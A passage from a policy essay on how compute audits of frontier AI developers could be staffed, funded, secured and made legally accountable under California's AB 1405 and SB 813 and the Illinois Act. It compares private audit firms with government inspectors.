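It would be better for the regulator to assign the auditor and pay it from a levy on developers. Large developers in Illinois will already pay fees towards running the scheme, so collecting the money would be straightforward. Assigning auditors would also stop a developer from choosing a lenient one. But officials would need to know enough to assign auditors well.

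### A shortage of suitable people

A compute audit requires people who can draw a valid sample, read scheduler logs, recognise the chips in a rack and follow a research project's code. Few individuals can do all of this, so the auditor will have to be a team. AB 1405 sensibly requires the team as a whole to have the necessary skills. The Illinois competence test mentions expertise in frontier model safety but not in hardware, so a firm could pass it without anyone who knows how a training cluster works.

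Under California's AB 1405, licensed accountants count as meeting the rules on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Their experience with sampling, evidence and conflicts of interest would be useful, and their profession also requires competence. But a financial auditor would need an engineer's help to tell an A100 from an H100, and mistaking an H100 for an A100 would miss 70 percent of the H100's computation.

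The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 for a related reason. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, the Chamber's representative called the bill premature because there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors, and warned that a register could lead to uneven audits and distrust. This is a strong objection to relying on the register alone, because the final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only where suitable ones exist, and compute auditors have few so far. However, standards usually come from people doing the work, and SB 813 requires working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing companies to help write them.

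Having too few clients may be as much of a problem as having too few experts. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 rule, which used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, to cover at most 15 companies. A specialist firm that audited three of them would get about a third of its audit income from each, and losing one could put it out of business. The European emissions system covers thousands of sites, so it can support many verifiers without any of them depending on a single client.

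Experts also move between the AI industry and the bodies that oversee it. Of the 18 people listed as writers or advisers of *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third California's emergency services office. This is not improper, and an auditor who once ran a cluster will know where to look. A ban on everyone with recent industry experience could leave nobody able to do the job.

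### Liability for mistakes

An audit can fail because the company lied, because the auditor was careless, or because a sound method missed something by chance. If fraud affects 1 percent of a company's records, an auditor who checks 300 at random will miss it about one time in 20. Punishing that auditor would be unfair, so liability should depend on whether the auditor followed the agreed method and reported its limits honestly.

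The state laws give little detail on how much an auditor might have to pay. Under AB 1405, a violation can lead to removal from the register, after a chance to correct it, and to referral to the attorney general. The Illinois Act provides for civil penalties, but only the state's attorney general can seek them, and people harmed by a model can't sue under the Act itself.

The harder dispute in California was over how much legal protection an audit should give the developer. An early draft of SB 813, available in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* described this protection as an immunity shield and noted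 that the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Business groups and consumer lawyers both opposed the bill.

Legal protection would have given developers a strong reason to submit to checks voluntarily, but it would also have made a lenient certifier very valuable to them. The final law dropped the presumption, and an audit is now relevant evidence in court but doesn't decide the case. That seems right, especially for compute audits, because an accurate count of chip-hours is almost no evidence of whether a model was safe to release.

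### Security vetting and what auditors may keep

Someone who has audited several leading developers would be an attractive target for spies and rival companies, but the audit provisions in Illinois and California do not require background checks for individual auditors. Illinois leaves security to the developer, which may impose protocols on the auditor. These protocols protect secrets, but a developer could also use them to delay an unwelcome auditor or forbid the tools needed to compare two large logs.

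A government body could vet auditors once and give developers a list of people they must admit. Developers could still set security rules for the audit room, such as searching auditors at the door and requiring them to use company-owned computers. Vetting would reduce deliberate leaks but not careless ones, so auditors should leave with as little information as possible.

The states differ on what an auditor may keep. AB 1405 requires an auditor to keep whatever is needed to support its results for at least 10 years, while the Illinois Act lets a developer forbid an auditor to copy, keep or remove materials. The two laws cover different audits, but a firm that examined the same cluster for both could be required to keep records for one report and forbidden to keep them for the other.

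Sealed records are one possible solution. The auditor would keep its own conclusions and the fingerprints of the records it had checked, while the company stored the originals. If someone later challenged the audit, a second auditor could use the fingerprints to check whether the records had changed. California regulators would still have to decide whether keeping fingerprints satisfies the 10-year rule.

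### Private auditors or government inspectors

The case for private auditors is mainly practical. Audit firms can pay closer to industry salaries than a state agency can, and one firm can apply the same methods in several states. A company may also be more willing to open its logs to a firm bound by contract than to officials whose files might end up in court or with another government. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, told the California hearing that business could not function without audited financial statements. Senator Jerry McNerney's office argues in its press release on SB 813 that California had to act because the federal government was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks.

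Government inspectors have powers that a contract can't give a private auditor. They can arrive unannounced, demand documents from suppliers, and punish people who lie to them. They also don't depend on the company for future work. Most importantly, they can combine reports from different companies. If a developer split a training run between its own cluster and two cloud providers, three private auditors could each approve an accurate report without any of them seeing the whole run. An official with all three reports could add up the compute.

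Government inspectors have weaknesses too. An agency may struggle to recruit engineers, and a government that wants its country's companies to beat foreign rivals may not inspect them closely. Officials could also misuse what they learn or put pressure on a company for political reasons. A private auditor can at least publish a finding that embarrasses the government, if its contract allows.

The emissions system uses both private auditors and public inspectors, and compute reporting could as well. Private teams would do the slow annual work of reconciling chip lists, logs and bills. A smaller public inspectorate would supervise them, repeat some of their checks without warning, and search for undeclared compute. For that, the inspectorate would need the full audit reports, because the redacted copies that Illinois officials will receive may leave out the totals they would have to add up.
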